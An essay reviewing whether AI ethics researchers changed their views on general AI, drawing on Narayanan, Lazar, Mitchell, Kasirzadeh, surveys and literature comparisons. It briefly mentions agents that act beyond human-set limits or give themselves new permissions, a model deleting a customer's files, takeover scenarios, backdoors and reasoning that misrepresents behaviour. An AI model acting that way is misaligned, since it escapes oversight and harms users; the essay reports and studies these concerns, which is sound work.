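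His new evidence came from his team's reliability tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose two agents each score 70% on a set of office tasks. One always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the rest, so a manager can safely give it those 70. The other has a 30% chance of failing each time it attempts any task. If it repeats one task every weekday, its chance of getting through the week without a failure is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A benchmark that reports only the average would give both agents the same score.

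Narayanan concluded that, for the time being, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without a person, and handling high-stakes tasks. He also reported that writing code had been only about a third of software engineers' work, and that people were still needed to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. A critic can reply that reliability will improve as accuracy did. Narayanan hoped it would, and if it does, his rule describes agents in 2026 rather than a permanent limit.

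In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their case for slow impact applied "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". In 2026 Narayanan called their framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improving AI as an example of what might cause one. This small change in wording allows for an exception that the earlier sentence seemed to rule out.

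He didn't expect the exception to arrive suddenly. He argued that self-improvement, AGI and superintelligence are different kinds of progress, and that none automatically brings the others. A superintelligent machine that designed a cancer drug would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. He thought self-improvement might greatly increase a model's speed and efficiency, which are easy to check, but doubted it would do the same for creativity, which nobody knows how to test. Mathematics complicates this distinction, because a proof can take great creativity to find, yet a computer can check it.

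### Preparing for more capable systems

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, led one of the largest attempts to study how AI may change society before it does. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues expected large technology companies to put AI assistants into platforms with billions of users, and thought ethicists should try to work out the consequences beforehand. They called their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics", speculative because many of the systems didn't exist yet, and sociotechnical because it also examined the people and institutions that would use them. The dozens of co-authors included Laura Weidinger, who had sorted the harms of language models into observed and anticipated ones, and Zachary Kenton, who had signed both the FAccT statement and the extinction statement in 2023.

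Seth Lazar, a general co-chair of FAccT in 2022, gave the fullest defence of this kind of work in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025). The Knight First Amendment Institute published it nine days after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Lazar argued that ethicists should look ahead when four conditions hold: progress is rapid, products follow discoveries quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence which one happens. He thought AI met all four.

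Lazar acknowledged that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the second condition. He replied that the companies that build or finance the most advanced models also run the software much of the economy depends on, so they can deliver a new model to billions of people with an ordinary update. He thought some uses would still spread slowly and others overnight.

Ethicists are not noted for their success as prophets, and Lazar did not ask them to predict how everything would turn out. He proposed a more limited method:

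1. Take a plausible extension of a system that already exists.
2. Assume that it enters a society with roughly today's laws, companies and customs.
3. Identify the features of the system that would make particular good or bad outcomes more likely there.
4. Use the answers to change the design, the rules or both.

Lazar applied this to agents built on language models. Such agents will act for their users in an economy where a few platform companies already have a lot of power, so he expected them to increase those companies' power unless somebody designs them differently. Other forces may still offset this effect. Kapoor evidently took the concern seriously, since he wrote a paper with Lazar and Noam Kolt in 2025 arguing against agents that platforms control.

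Lazar called the range of futures that people can study this way the "technological horizon". Beyond it, either the system or the society is so unfamiliar that people have little to reason from.

He also answered the two moral objections that earlier critics had made to talk of advanced AI. The first was that it spreads hype. He replied that a conditional statement can't do so, because someone who says "if agents become reliable, then this will follow" isn't predicting that they will. His logic is right, but he is too optimistic, since readers often forget the "if" and salesmen have good reason to leave it out. The second objection was that such talk distracts from present harms. He replied that whether one cause takes attention from another is an empirical question, and that future harms might be worse than present ones.

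One of his arguments drew on the ethics community's own history. Biased machine learning had done less damage than readers of the research might have feared, he wrote, because researchers exposed the problem early, proposed ways to reduce it and argued against deploying systems whose bias nobody could fix. On this account, the fairness researchers of the 2010s were themselves practising anticipatory ethics, including some who had called general AI a distraction.

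The comparison is a good one, but modern machine learning may have done limited damage partly because few organisations had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most still used decades-old statistics for such decisions. The researchers' warnings may be one reason for that caution. The two explanations are hard to separate, and either way people were harmed, including those whom COMPAS wrongly scored as risky.

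The method is hardest to apply to what Lazar called transformative AI, systems with unprecedented abilities that rapidly change almost every part of society. He compared predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress to predicting the results of a genie granting infinite wishes. But he thought there was a "non-trivial prospect" of such AI within ten years. He also thought it would probably resemble existing models in design and come from the same companies, so people could start preparing for it.

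He suggested that ethicists begin with the companies' own plans. Even if a company built a superintelligence that was safe and did what people want, citizens might still lose control of their government to it. If the company hasn't considered how citizens would keep control, they have a reason to object now. Ethicists could also list the assumptions that transformative AI would undermine. For example, moral and political theories assume that people are roughly equal in ability and depend on one another, but a software agent could copy itself or merge with another.

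The second step of Lazar's method asks ethicists to hold society more or less fixed, but transformative AI by definition changes almost all of it. Lazar saw this problem and accepted that ethicists would have to study how one change leads to the next. Doing so brings them close to the broad predictions that his method was meant to avoid. The method works well for AI agents but much less well for transformative AI.

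In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and her colleagues opposed building such agents, arguing that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. They treated autonomy as a matter of degree and defined a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set.

Software that handles a company's bills can have different levels of autonomy. At a low level, it reads each bill and suggests whether to pay. At a higher level, it chooses which records to check and prepares the payment, but waits for an accountant to approve it. At a still higher level, it pays ordinary bills without asking and refers unusual ones to her. A fully autonomous version could write and run a new program to move money between accounts, even though nobody had foreseen or permitted that. Each step saves the accountant time but removes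 a point at which she could catch a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues preferred semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. Their balance of risk and benefit depends on how much autonomy they have, how complicated their tasks are and what the person actually does.

Programmers already use agents that write and run code, and these are among the most useful AI products, so a developer might find this line hard to draw. It depends on whether an agent can act "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that can run code only inside a closed test environment is still within limits, while one that can give itself new permissions is not. But limits work only if they are enforced, and a person who has to approve 500 actions an hour will soon approve them all without reading. The recommendation is therefore clearer about what companies shouldn't build than about how much control is enough.

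The argument doesn't depend on a date for AGI or on a claim that machines understand anything. It also fits well with Mitchell's opposition to AGI as a goal. If nobody should build a system that can do anything without supervision, researchers shouldn't make such a system the purpose of their field.

### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed both the FAccT statement and the extinction statement, argued that AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually as well as through a single decisive event. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller risks that don't look existential can build up until they pass a critical threshold. These are the risks people usually call ethical or social, which the AI ethics community had studied for years. Most arguments about existential risk from AI describe a single decisive event,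 such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. Kasirzadeh called this the decisive hypothesis and quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who defined an existential catastrophe as a decisive moment and not as "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

If she is right, the old dispute over whether to work on present harms or on extinction rests partly on a mistake, because some work on present harms also addresses the risk of extinction or permanent collapse. Dori-Hacohen had made a similar argument when she objected to the pause letter.

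The obvious objection to the idea of an accumulative catastrophe is that societies recover. People have lived through propaganda, fraud, unemployment and bad governments, and most of these harms did not accumulate indefinitely. An accumulative catastrophe requires harm to outpace repair for a long time. Suppose, in invented units, that AI does *h* units of damage to a society's institutions each year, people repair *r* units, and the society collapses when unrepaired damage reaches *T*. If *r* is at least as large as *h*, the society never collapses. Otherwise it collapses after *T* / (*h* − *r*) years. With *T* at 40 and *h* at 10, a society that repairs 8 units a year collapses after 20 years, and one that repairs 6 collapses after 10.

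One reply, using the same simple model, is that some harms reduce *r* itself. A society notices and corrects its mistakes through courts, newspapers and elections, so fake evidence, mass surveillance or a public that no longer believes anything can weaken the repair as well as add to the damage. A loss that looks bearable this year can then make next year's harder to undo. Several harms may also happen at once, as when a cyberattack cuts off electricity during an election in which voters already distrust official announcements.

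The complaint that nobody knows where the threshold lies is harder to answer. Believers in the accumulative hypothesis can always say that society is getting closer to it, and no ordinary year will prove them wrong. The decisive hypothesis is also hard to test, because a machine that might take over tomorrow leaves no evidence today. But researchers can measure some parts of the accumulative process, such as how long courts take to correct wrongful benefit decisions, or whether people can still tell real recordings from fake ones.

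The term "existential risk" could also become too broad to help anyone decide what to work on first. If it covers any harm that might add to a future collapse, it covers both a biased advertisement and an AI-designed virus. The accumulative view is most useful for identifying particular harms that spread, reinforce one another or damage a society's ability to recover. An unfair hiring program is wrong even if it does none of these things, and nobody should have to link it to the end of civilisation to get it fixed.

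Kasirzadeh continued to treat the two fields as parts of one problem in her later work. In a 2026 study, she and Gyevnár looked for ways to bridge the divide between the fields.

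## Which evidence changed minds, and which did not?

Few of the best-known ethics researchers have written that new evidence changed their minds about general AI. The clearest case is Seth Lazar, who now thinks AGI is close and has named the models he regards as turning points. Arvind Narayanan gave up the distraction argument, but he still expects humanlike AI to take a long time. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender still hold the main conclusions they held before ChatGPT, though Bender now supports hers with different arguments.

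### Dated pairs of statements

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan responded to the extinction statement in May 2023, two and a half months after GPT-4's release. They already accepted that AI capabilities had advanced sharply. They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI would require a scientific advance nobody could foresee, and they used that belief as a premise without disputing it.

Seth Lazar told Imbue in a March 2024 interview (*Seth Lazar, Australian National University*) that language models had "an underlying moral understanding" of concepts that programmers had previously had to turn into mathematics. But he thought that fear of human extinction had led to bad decisions about regulating models that people didn't yet understand well enough. He also suspected that people liked the subject of extinction because almost everyone agrees it would be bad, which spared them harder moral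 questions.

By 2026 Lazar sounded very different. In the slides for his talk *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, he wrote that AGI "might kill us all" and told his audience not to downplay this because it seems like science fiction. He thought AGI, in the sense of a system that can do expert work in any field without supervision, was "very close", and that the main gaps were memory and creativity. He named three turning points: GPT-4, then o1 (OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length), then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He wrote that anyone in 2022 would have called today's coding agents AGI.

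This is a real change on the first of the four questions, whether general AI is near, though the list of models is a reconstruction. GPT-4 did not persuade Lazar at the time that preventing extinction was a global priority, since he denied this after the model came out. The slides don't show that he accepts it now. He wrote that preventing extinction was mostly a matter of political will and "not so interesting for a philosopher", and his laboratory works mainly on what happens if AGI doesn't kill everyone. He was worried about concentrated power in 2023 and still is.

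Narayanan's statements are harder to compare because he has used "general AI" in more than one sense. In 2019 he told an audience that experts expected general AI in about 50 years and tended to be too optimistic. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he agreed with one version of the claim that AGI is already here. He meant that existing models could transform the economy even if they never improved, once organisations had spent a couple of decades adapting to them. He saw "still a very long way to go" before AI thinks as people do. The apparent change in his view is therefore mostly a change of definition.

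He did change his mind about the distraction argument, which belongs to the fourth question, whether talk of general AI does harm. But none of the reasons he gave concerned any model's performance.

The table covers the other six researchers.

| Researcher | Earlier statement | Later statement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iason Gabriel | 2020: asks which values powerful AI should follow | 2024: studies the ethics of assistants that don't exist yet | Little; he took advanced AI seriously from the start |
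| Margaret Mitchell | 2021 and 2023: language models have no minds, and suggesting otherwise misleads people | 2025: nobody should build fully autonomous agents or make AGI the field's goal | The systems she writes about |
| Deborah Raji | 2021: benchmarks don't measure general ability | 2023: science-fiction stories distract people from tractable problems | No visible change |
| Timnit Gebru | 2016: not worried about machines taking over | 2026: godlike machines don't exist | No visible change |
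| Emily Bender | 2020: a pure language model can't do simple sums | 2026: "AI" does not name a coherent set of technologies | The argument, but not the conclusion |
| Meredith Whittaker | 2023: warnings of extinction are a ghost story | 2025: AI agents need dangerous access to private data | The systems she criticises |

In 2020 Gabriel was already at DeepMind, a company founded to build general AI, so he is unlikely to have been a sceptic who later changed his mind. Mitchell's turn to agents implies that she thinks companies may soon trust them with serious tasks, but she has given no AGI forecast to compare with an earlier one. Raji's statements in the table predate reasoning models and useful agents, so we can't infer her view of either from them.

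In 2020 Bender and Koller made a testable prediction about arithmetic, which GPT-3's output soon refuted. By 2026 Bender was arguing that the term "AI" misleads people and that they should resist the products sold under it, and a model's correct arithmetic can't refute those arguments.

### What the models did

GPT-3 surprised researchers in 2020 because a user could teach it a task by typing a few solved examples, with no further training. In OpenAI's tests, it got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit ones, a quarter of four-digit ones and a tenth of five-digit ones. Fewer than 1% of the three-digit sums that OpenAI searched for appeared in the training data, so memorised answers can't explain the 80%. But a system that had properly learned to carry digits shouldn't get so much worse as the numbers get longer. OpenAI's researchers also admitted that the examples might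 only remind the model of a task it had met in training. That possibility matters much more to someone studying how learning works than to someone who wants to know how many tasks one model can do.

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected within days that the model might have seen exam questions in training, an objection that tests with new questions can settle. They cited a test by the programmer Horace He, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming contest problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. OpenAI had checked for copied questions by matching strings of text, which can miss reworded questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that even a score unaffected by copied questions would be weak evidence of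 how well the model could do legal work, because a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day. Only trials in real offices can settle that objection.

From late 2024, companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These were much better at mathematics, logic and programming, but not at booking a flight or organising an event, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026). 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, so it has no obvious reason to play down progress. It also reported that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from letting models work longer on each problem, which requires more computer chips and is hard to repeat on the same scale. One senior employee of an AI company had hoped that skill at problems with checkable answers would carry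 over to everything else. When it didn't, he concluded that AGI was further away than he had thought. Lazar drew the opposite conclusion and counts the first of these models as a turning point towards AGI.

Companies had promised that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Newport that the companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools", and that language models would never deliver what the companies had promised.

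In March 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that the best model then available could finish, half the time, software tasks that took a person about an hour, and that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. The tasks were only about a fifth as long if METR required success 80% of the time, so sceptics could fairly question the model's reliability. The tools then improved quickly. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it would take a decade to make agents work. Two months later, according to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Karpathy tried some new coding agents and said, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Wiblin had been preparing an episode on why people were becoming more pessimistic about AI progress, and admits that its timing was terrible.

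Karpathy's reversal suggests that people are persuaded when a tool does their own work, though he isn't an ethics researcher. A sociologist who interviews people about their benefit claims may have had no such experience. If she mostly hears about AI from claimants whom a program has wrongly cut off, she can reasonably think less of it than a programmer does. Each may overestimate how typical their own experience is.

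**Proofs.** In 2026 AI began to solve famous problems in mathematics. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists the May disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, OpenAI's September proof of the Navier-Stokes problem about fluids, and hundreds more solutions in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it within a day (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

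These proofs answer several of the older objections. The training data could not have contained the answers, because nobody had them. People had also named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test, which counters the suspicion that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in a passage quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and adds that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. In his July keynote, Narayanan had claimed that AI lags far behind people in creativity, with Erdős problems as possible exceptions in a narrow field. The exceptions are now much bigger, though a Lean proof is also the kind of checkable task at which he expected AI to improve.

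De Toffoli and Duede reply that a proof should give people insight, and that this one doesn't. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Mathematicians therefore have good reason to keep working on the proof, but the missing explanation is a poor reason to doubt the ability of a system that helped settle a question people had failed to answer for 167 years.

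The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked the older scepticism in the title of his post on the news, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Many readers missed the joke and criticised him for insulting the models.

### What surveys add

Few ethics researchers write essays about AGI, so surveys might better show whether ordinary researchers changed their minds. The largest, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covered people who had posted AI papers online, including some social scientists who study AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran another survey for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025).

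| Survey | Respondents | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, May to June 2022 | 327 language researchers | Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% |
| Michael and colleagues, May to June 2022 | 327 language researchers | AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June to July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | AGI is inevitable | 51% |
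| AAAI, published 2025 | At most 475 people | Scaling up current approaches is unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI | 76% |

The wording matters in every row. Some respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey objected that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed to something milder, so 36% probably understates serious concern. Others disliked the suggestion that AI makes "decisions", since people choose the training data and where to use the system. The last two rows are compatible, because someone can think that AGI is inevitable, though not necessarily soon, and that it will take new methods.

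Sceptics cite the AAAI survey's 76% figure most, but it may come from far fewer people than they suppose. According to The Decoder, 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 53% were North American. Respondents could choose which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions about. Only 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems. If a similar share chose the questions on AGI, the figure represents 76% of about 160 people. The survey also predates the coding agents that impressed Karpathy and the proofs of 2026.

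O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. The answers fell into about fifty categories, so almost every category is small. Only 3.4% named existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues present as a corrective to AI safety's focus on distant dangers, but just 4.5% named bias, the AI ethics community's best-known subject, and 4.0% named problems of alignment and control. A more useful finding is that 10% of those who didn't think AGI inevitable worried most about hype, compared with 2% of those who did.

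Another survey of AI experts shows that their concern about catastrophe can be only weakly connected to when they expect AGI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements.

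Unlike these surveys, those reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, put the same question to researchers at different times. They asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. In the 2022 survey, that date had moved only to 2060, although GPT-3 had come out since the first survey. By October 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, it had moved to 2047.

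The 13-year jump is large, but the forecasts depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year when the chance would reach 50%, and their answers were about 17 years away. They asked other people for the chance by a given year, and those answers implied 34 years. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only a year on average. Most of those tasks already seemed fairly close, so their dates had less room to move, but the contrast also suggests that ChatGPT changed people's general impression of AI more than their detailed expectations.

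Mitchell had a different complaint about the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said it had left out FAccT and AIES. She was invited to take part but didn't, because she rarely answers emails from strangers asking her to do more work. No survey appears to have asked ethics researchers as a group about general AI. The nearest evidence comes incidentally from the 2022 survey, which donated $10 per respondent to a charity the respondent chose. A quarter of those who chose a charity picked DAIR, Gebru's institute. So language researchers sympathetic to the AI ethics community were common in a group that mostly saw progress towards AGI, but the published results don't show how those sympathetic researchers answered.

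### Other explanations

Impressive models are one reason more ethics researchers now write about general-purpose systems. The simplest other explanation is that people started using these systems. Fairness researchers study the systems that courts, schools and hospitals use, and after 2022 those included chatbots. A researcher could move from studying risk scores to studying chatbots without changing her beliefs about AGI. Wider use probably explains much of the change in research topics, but not Lazar's change of mind about how close AGI is.

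Legislators also needed advice, which explains the April 2023 brief on the EU AI Act better than excitement about GPT-4 does, because the brief covered simple statistical models as well as chatbots.

Funding could have influenced researchers' views either way. Funders linked to effective altruism supported work on advanced AI, including Alan Chan's, while the Ford Foundation and others paid for work on present harms. A grant seldom shows what a researcher would have believed without it. Researchers who were already worried about advanced AI were more likely to apply to funders who shared the worry.

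The last possibility is that a community's average opinion changed because people joined and left, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people at a conference think general AI deserves attention. Over five years, half the people on each side leave, and 50 newcomers arrive, 30 of whom think it deserves attention. The total is now 40 out of 100.

Some of the change in surveyed views may come from newcomers, because turnover in AI is fast. In Michael's survey, at least half of the respondents had published their first research on language in 2015 or later. Grace and colleagues drew each sample from people who had published in the previous year, so their two groups also differed. But it is hard to see how newcomers alone could have moved the forecast by 13 years in the roughly 15 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so many individuals must have changed their minds.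 Nobody has comparable figures for ethics researchers. Newcomers may account for more of the change at ethics conferences, since several of Chan's co-authors on the FAccT paper about agents came from AI safety.

### Why the same results left some people unmoved

Some objections to AI, such as Whittaker's warning about agents, don't depend on whether the technology works. An agent that books concert tickets and tells the user's friends needs access to a browser, a credit card, a calendar and private messages. The better the agent works, the more people will give it that access, and the more control they will hand to the company that runs it. Someone who fears concentrated power should therefore find a more capable agent more alarming.

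The same is true of complaints about labour and data. Only about a quarter of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. An illustrator whose drawings were used without her consent has the same grievance however capable the model is.

Objections about meaning are harder to judge. Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021 that readers supply the meaning in a language model's text. But a computer checked the Riemann proof using Lean, so the proof's correctness doesn't depend on a reader supplying meaning. A defender of Bender can reply that Lean also manipulates symbols without understanding them, so the proof shows only how far a system can get with form alone. That position is consistent, but if form alone can get that far, we learn very little about what models can do, or how dangerous they might be, from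 the claim that they don't understand.

People also had historical reasons to distrust grand claims. According to the AAAI report, the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. Some ethics researchers suspected companies' motives for making such claims. Someone with that suspicion will discount a company's announcement of a breakthrough, but should discount it much less when outsiders can check the result, as they could with the Riemann proof.

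Performance does bear on Gebru's charge that the companies sell "faulty, unreliable systems". She made it in October 2026, a month after OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. The proof doesn't refute the charge, because a model that can prove a hard theorem may still delete a customer's files, and in Narayanan's tests, reliability had improved much less than accuracy. More tests could refute it, but she hasn't said what result would.

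## Did the early dismissals shape what ethics researchers studied?

Some of the researchers who dismissed superintelligence in the 2010s built the tools that AI ethics is now best known for. Crawford and Gebru helped invent the datasheet for data sets, and Gebru also worked on the model card with Mitchell and Raji. Neither tool is much use for studying AI that hasn't been built yet. The dismissals may therefore have steered the field away from advanced AI, but people who cared about courts, hospitals and job applicants might have built the same tools even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

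### Tools for deployed systems

Fairness researchers began with mathematical measures, such as the error rates in the COMPAS dispute. Auditors use these measures to test a product from outside the company, and publishing the results can make the company improve it. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the face-analysis programs from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii that had done badly in *Gender Shades*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of that first audit, and the programs' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

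Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.5%. This suggests that public embarrassment had helped the companies in the first audit improve, though there are no earlier scores to show how much Amazon and Kairos had improved over the same months.

The improvement was also narrow. By the time of *Saving Face* (2020), auditors had publicly tested Microsoft and Amazon on guessing gender, and the gap between each company's best and worst results for different groups was at most half a percentage point. On guessing age, the gap was about 29 points for both companies. If companies mainly fix what someone has tested, auditors will struggle to cover a chatbot with thousands of uses. But they have begun testing general-purpose products. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measures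 gender and skin-tone bias in image generators from Google and OpenAI.

Datasheets and model cards are meant to catch problems before an audit. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing how it works and what it is for. A skewed data set can affect every program that learns from it, much as a faulty capacitor can upset a whole circuit. The makers of a data set answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and upkeep, including whether the people in the data consented and how much any crowdworkers earned. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the answers because they hoped that writing them would make people reconsider what they were collecting. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove that its contents are true.

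A model card does a similar job for a trained model, in one or two pages. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked developers to state what the model is for, what it is not for, and how well it works for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. They illustrated the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, but the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men. The judges considered women and Black people separately, and concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women. Separate error rates for women and for Black people can likewise hide a high error rate for Black women.

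Some ethics researchers also involve the people a system affects in designing or checking it, but these participatory methods remain a small part of the field. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of the 4,226 ethics papers it identified, 94 (about 2%) were mainly about participation.

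### What FAccT published and what it left out

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) sorted the conference's 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 by hand, then checked for patterns with software that groups papers by their words and citations. Fairness appeared in 69% of the papers, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. The researchers had not planned a category for long-term impact but added one after reading a sample, and 17% of the papers fell into it. The most common subject in that category was trust and disinformation, so "long-term" meant something quite different here from what it meant to Bostrom.

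The big gap was regulation, as most papers on accountability proposed technical auditing tools or industry standards, and few discussed how a government might enforce anything. Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organised for FAccT. Respondents complained that the work was too narrow, too American and too far from the people it was supposed to help. One could not remember reading a FAccT paper that had nothing to do with machine learning. When asked which further values the conference should take up, respondents listed many, including safety, dignity, solidarity and care. Only 60 of the 918 people the researchers emailed replied, so the complaints may come from the most dissatisfied or most devoted members.

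In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 526 papers from FAccT and AIES over the same four years. They called a paper concrete if it dealt with an existing use of AI or with particular people, and abstract if it relied on thought experiments, universal principles or pure mathematics. By this test, 52% were concrete. Overall, 40% of the papers did not mention that AI might affect some groups worse than others, though this share fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021. Many papers that used the COMPAS data aimed to make the risk scores fairer but did not address why the police arrest some people more than others, or whether better scores would help anyone.

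A study by Birhane and colleagues contains the clearest written link between the early dismissals and the field's agenda. They warned that philosophical ethics can veer towards hypothetical questions such as "threats from super-intelligence", at the expense of people whom AI is already harming, and they counted the move towards concrete papers as progress. But they were at least as critical of fairness formulas. Because they put both topics in the same abstract category, their figures can't show how many papers on superintelligence the two conferences published, or whether that number fell.

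### Ethics and safety papers compared

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared papers from AI ethics and AI safety, which makes it possible to see what ethics researchers left to others. They had collected 3,555 papers by July 2025. For ethics, they included every paper from FAccT (942) and AIES (833). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the other 1,780 papers from an existing collection of published safety research and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including work that no journal had reviewed.

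The safety set includes some work that is not about safety. Its laboratories include Meta and Google Research, which publish on almost everything, and one of its papers, *Consistency Models*, presents a faster way to generate images. The ethics set covers only FAccT and AIES, which are part of the field. In Silva's much larger collection, about two thirds of ethics papers appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences.

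Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the words in the two sets of papers. One of the researchers also read each paper's title and abstract and labelled it with up to three risks and remedies. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one set. Only ethics papers dealt with racial disparity, face recognition, or recourse, which is a person's ability to get an automated decision changed. Safety papers covered catastrophic risk, hidden "backdoors" in models, AI systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match what they are doing. Only safety papers discussed what the world might be like after AGI arrives.

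That last finding reflects where people publish as well as what they think. Lazar helped run FAccT, but he published his essay on transformative AI elsewhere, so it is not in the ethics set. Other ethics researchers who want to write about life after AGI may do the same.

The fields also shared a good many problems, though they often wanted different things from the answers:

- **Explanations.** Ethics researchers ask whether a person whom a program has refused a loan can understand and use the explanation. Safety researchers want to see what is happening inside the model so that they can monitor and control it.
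- **Benchmarks.** Both distrust inflated scores. One side worries about unfair results, the other about misuse and loss of control.
- **Data.** Ethics papers ask where the data came from and who owns it, and safety papers how it affects what a model can do and what it memorises.
- **Human values.** Both study how to find out what people want and get machines to act on it.

The two fields shared problems, but this did not lead to much discussion between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. They treated a score of 3 or 4 as high, so there are four possible modes, one for each combination of high and low scores.

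| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |

A confrontational paper rejects the other field's perspective. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's example is *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, in which Raji and her colleagues argued that fears of losing control assume that AI works better than it often does. In compartmentalised coexistence, authors present both fields' concerns without discussing where they conflict. In critical bridging, authors address the disagreement and still build something that serves both fields.

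Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which fits the public quarrels of 2023. But only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers were confrontational over the whole period, so hardly any ethics researchers were attacking AI safety in their published work.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's famous figure, that 95.4% of all papers were disengaged, is easy to misread. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper about bias in skin-cancer software gets the lowest marks if it never mentions AI safety. Three quarters of the ethics papers did not refer to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers did not refer to AI ethics. Most of these papers were probably on topics that didn't involve the other field.

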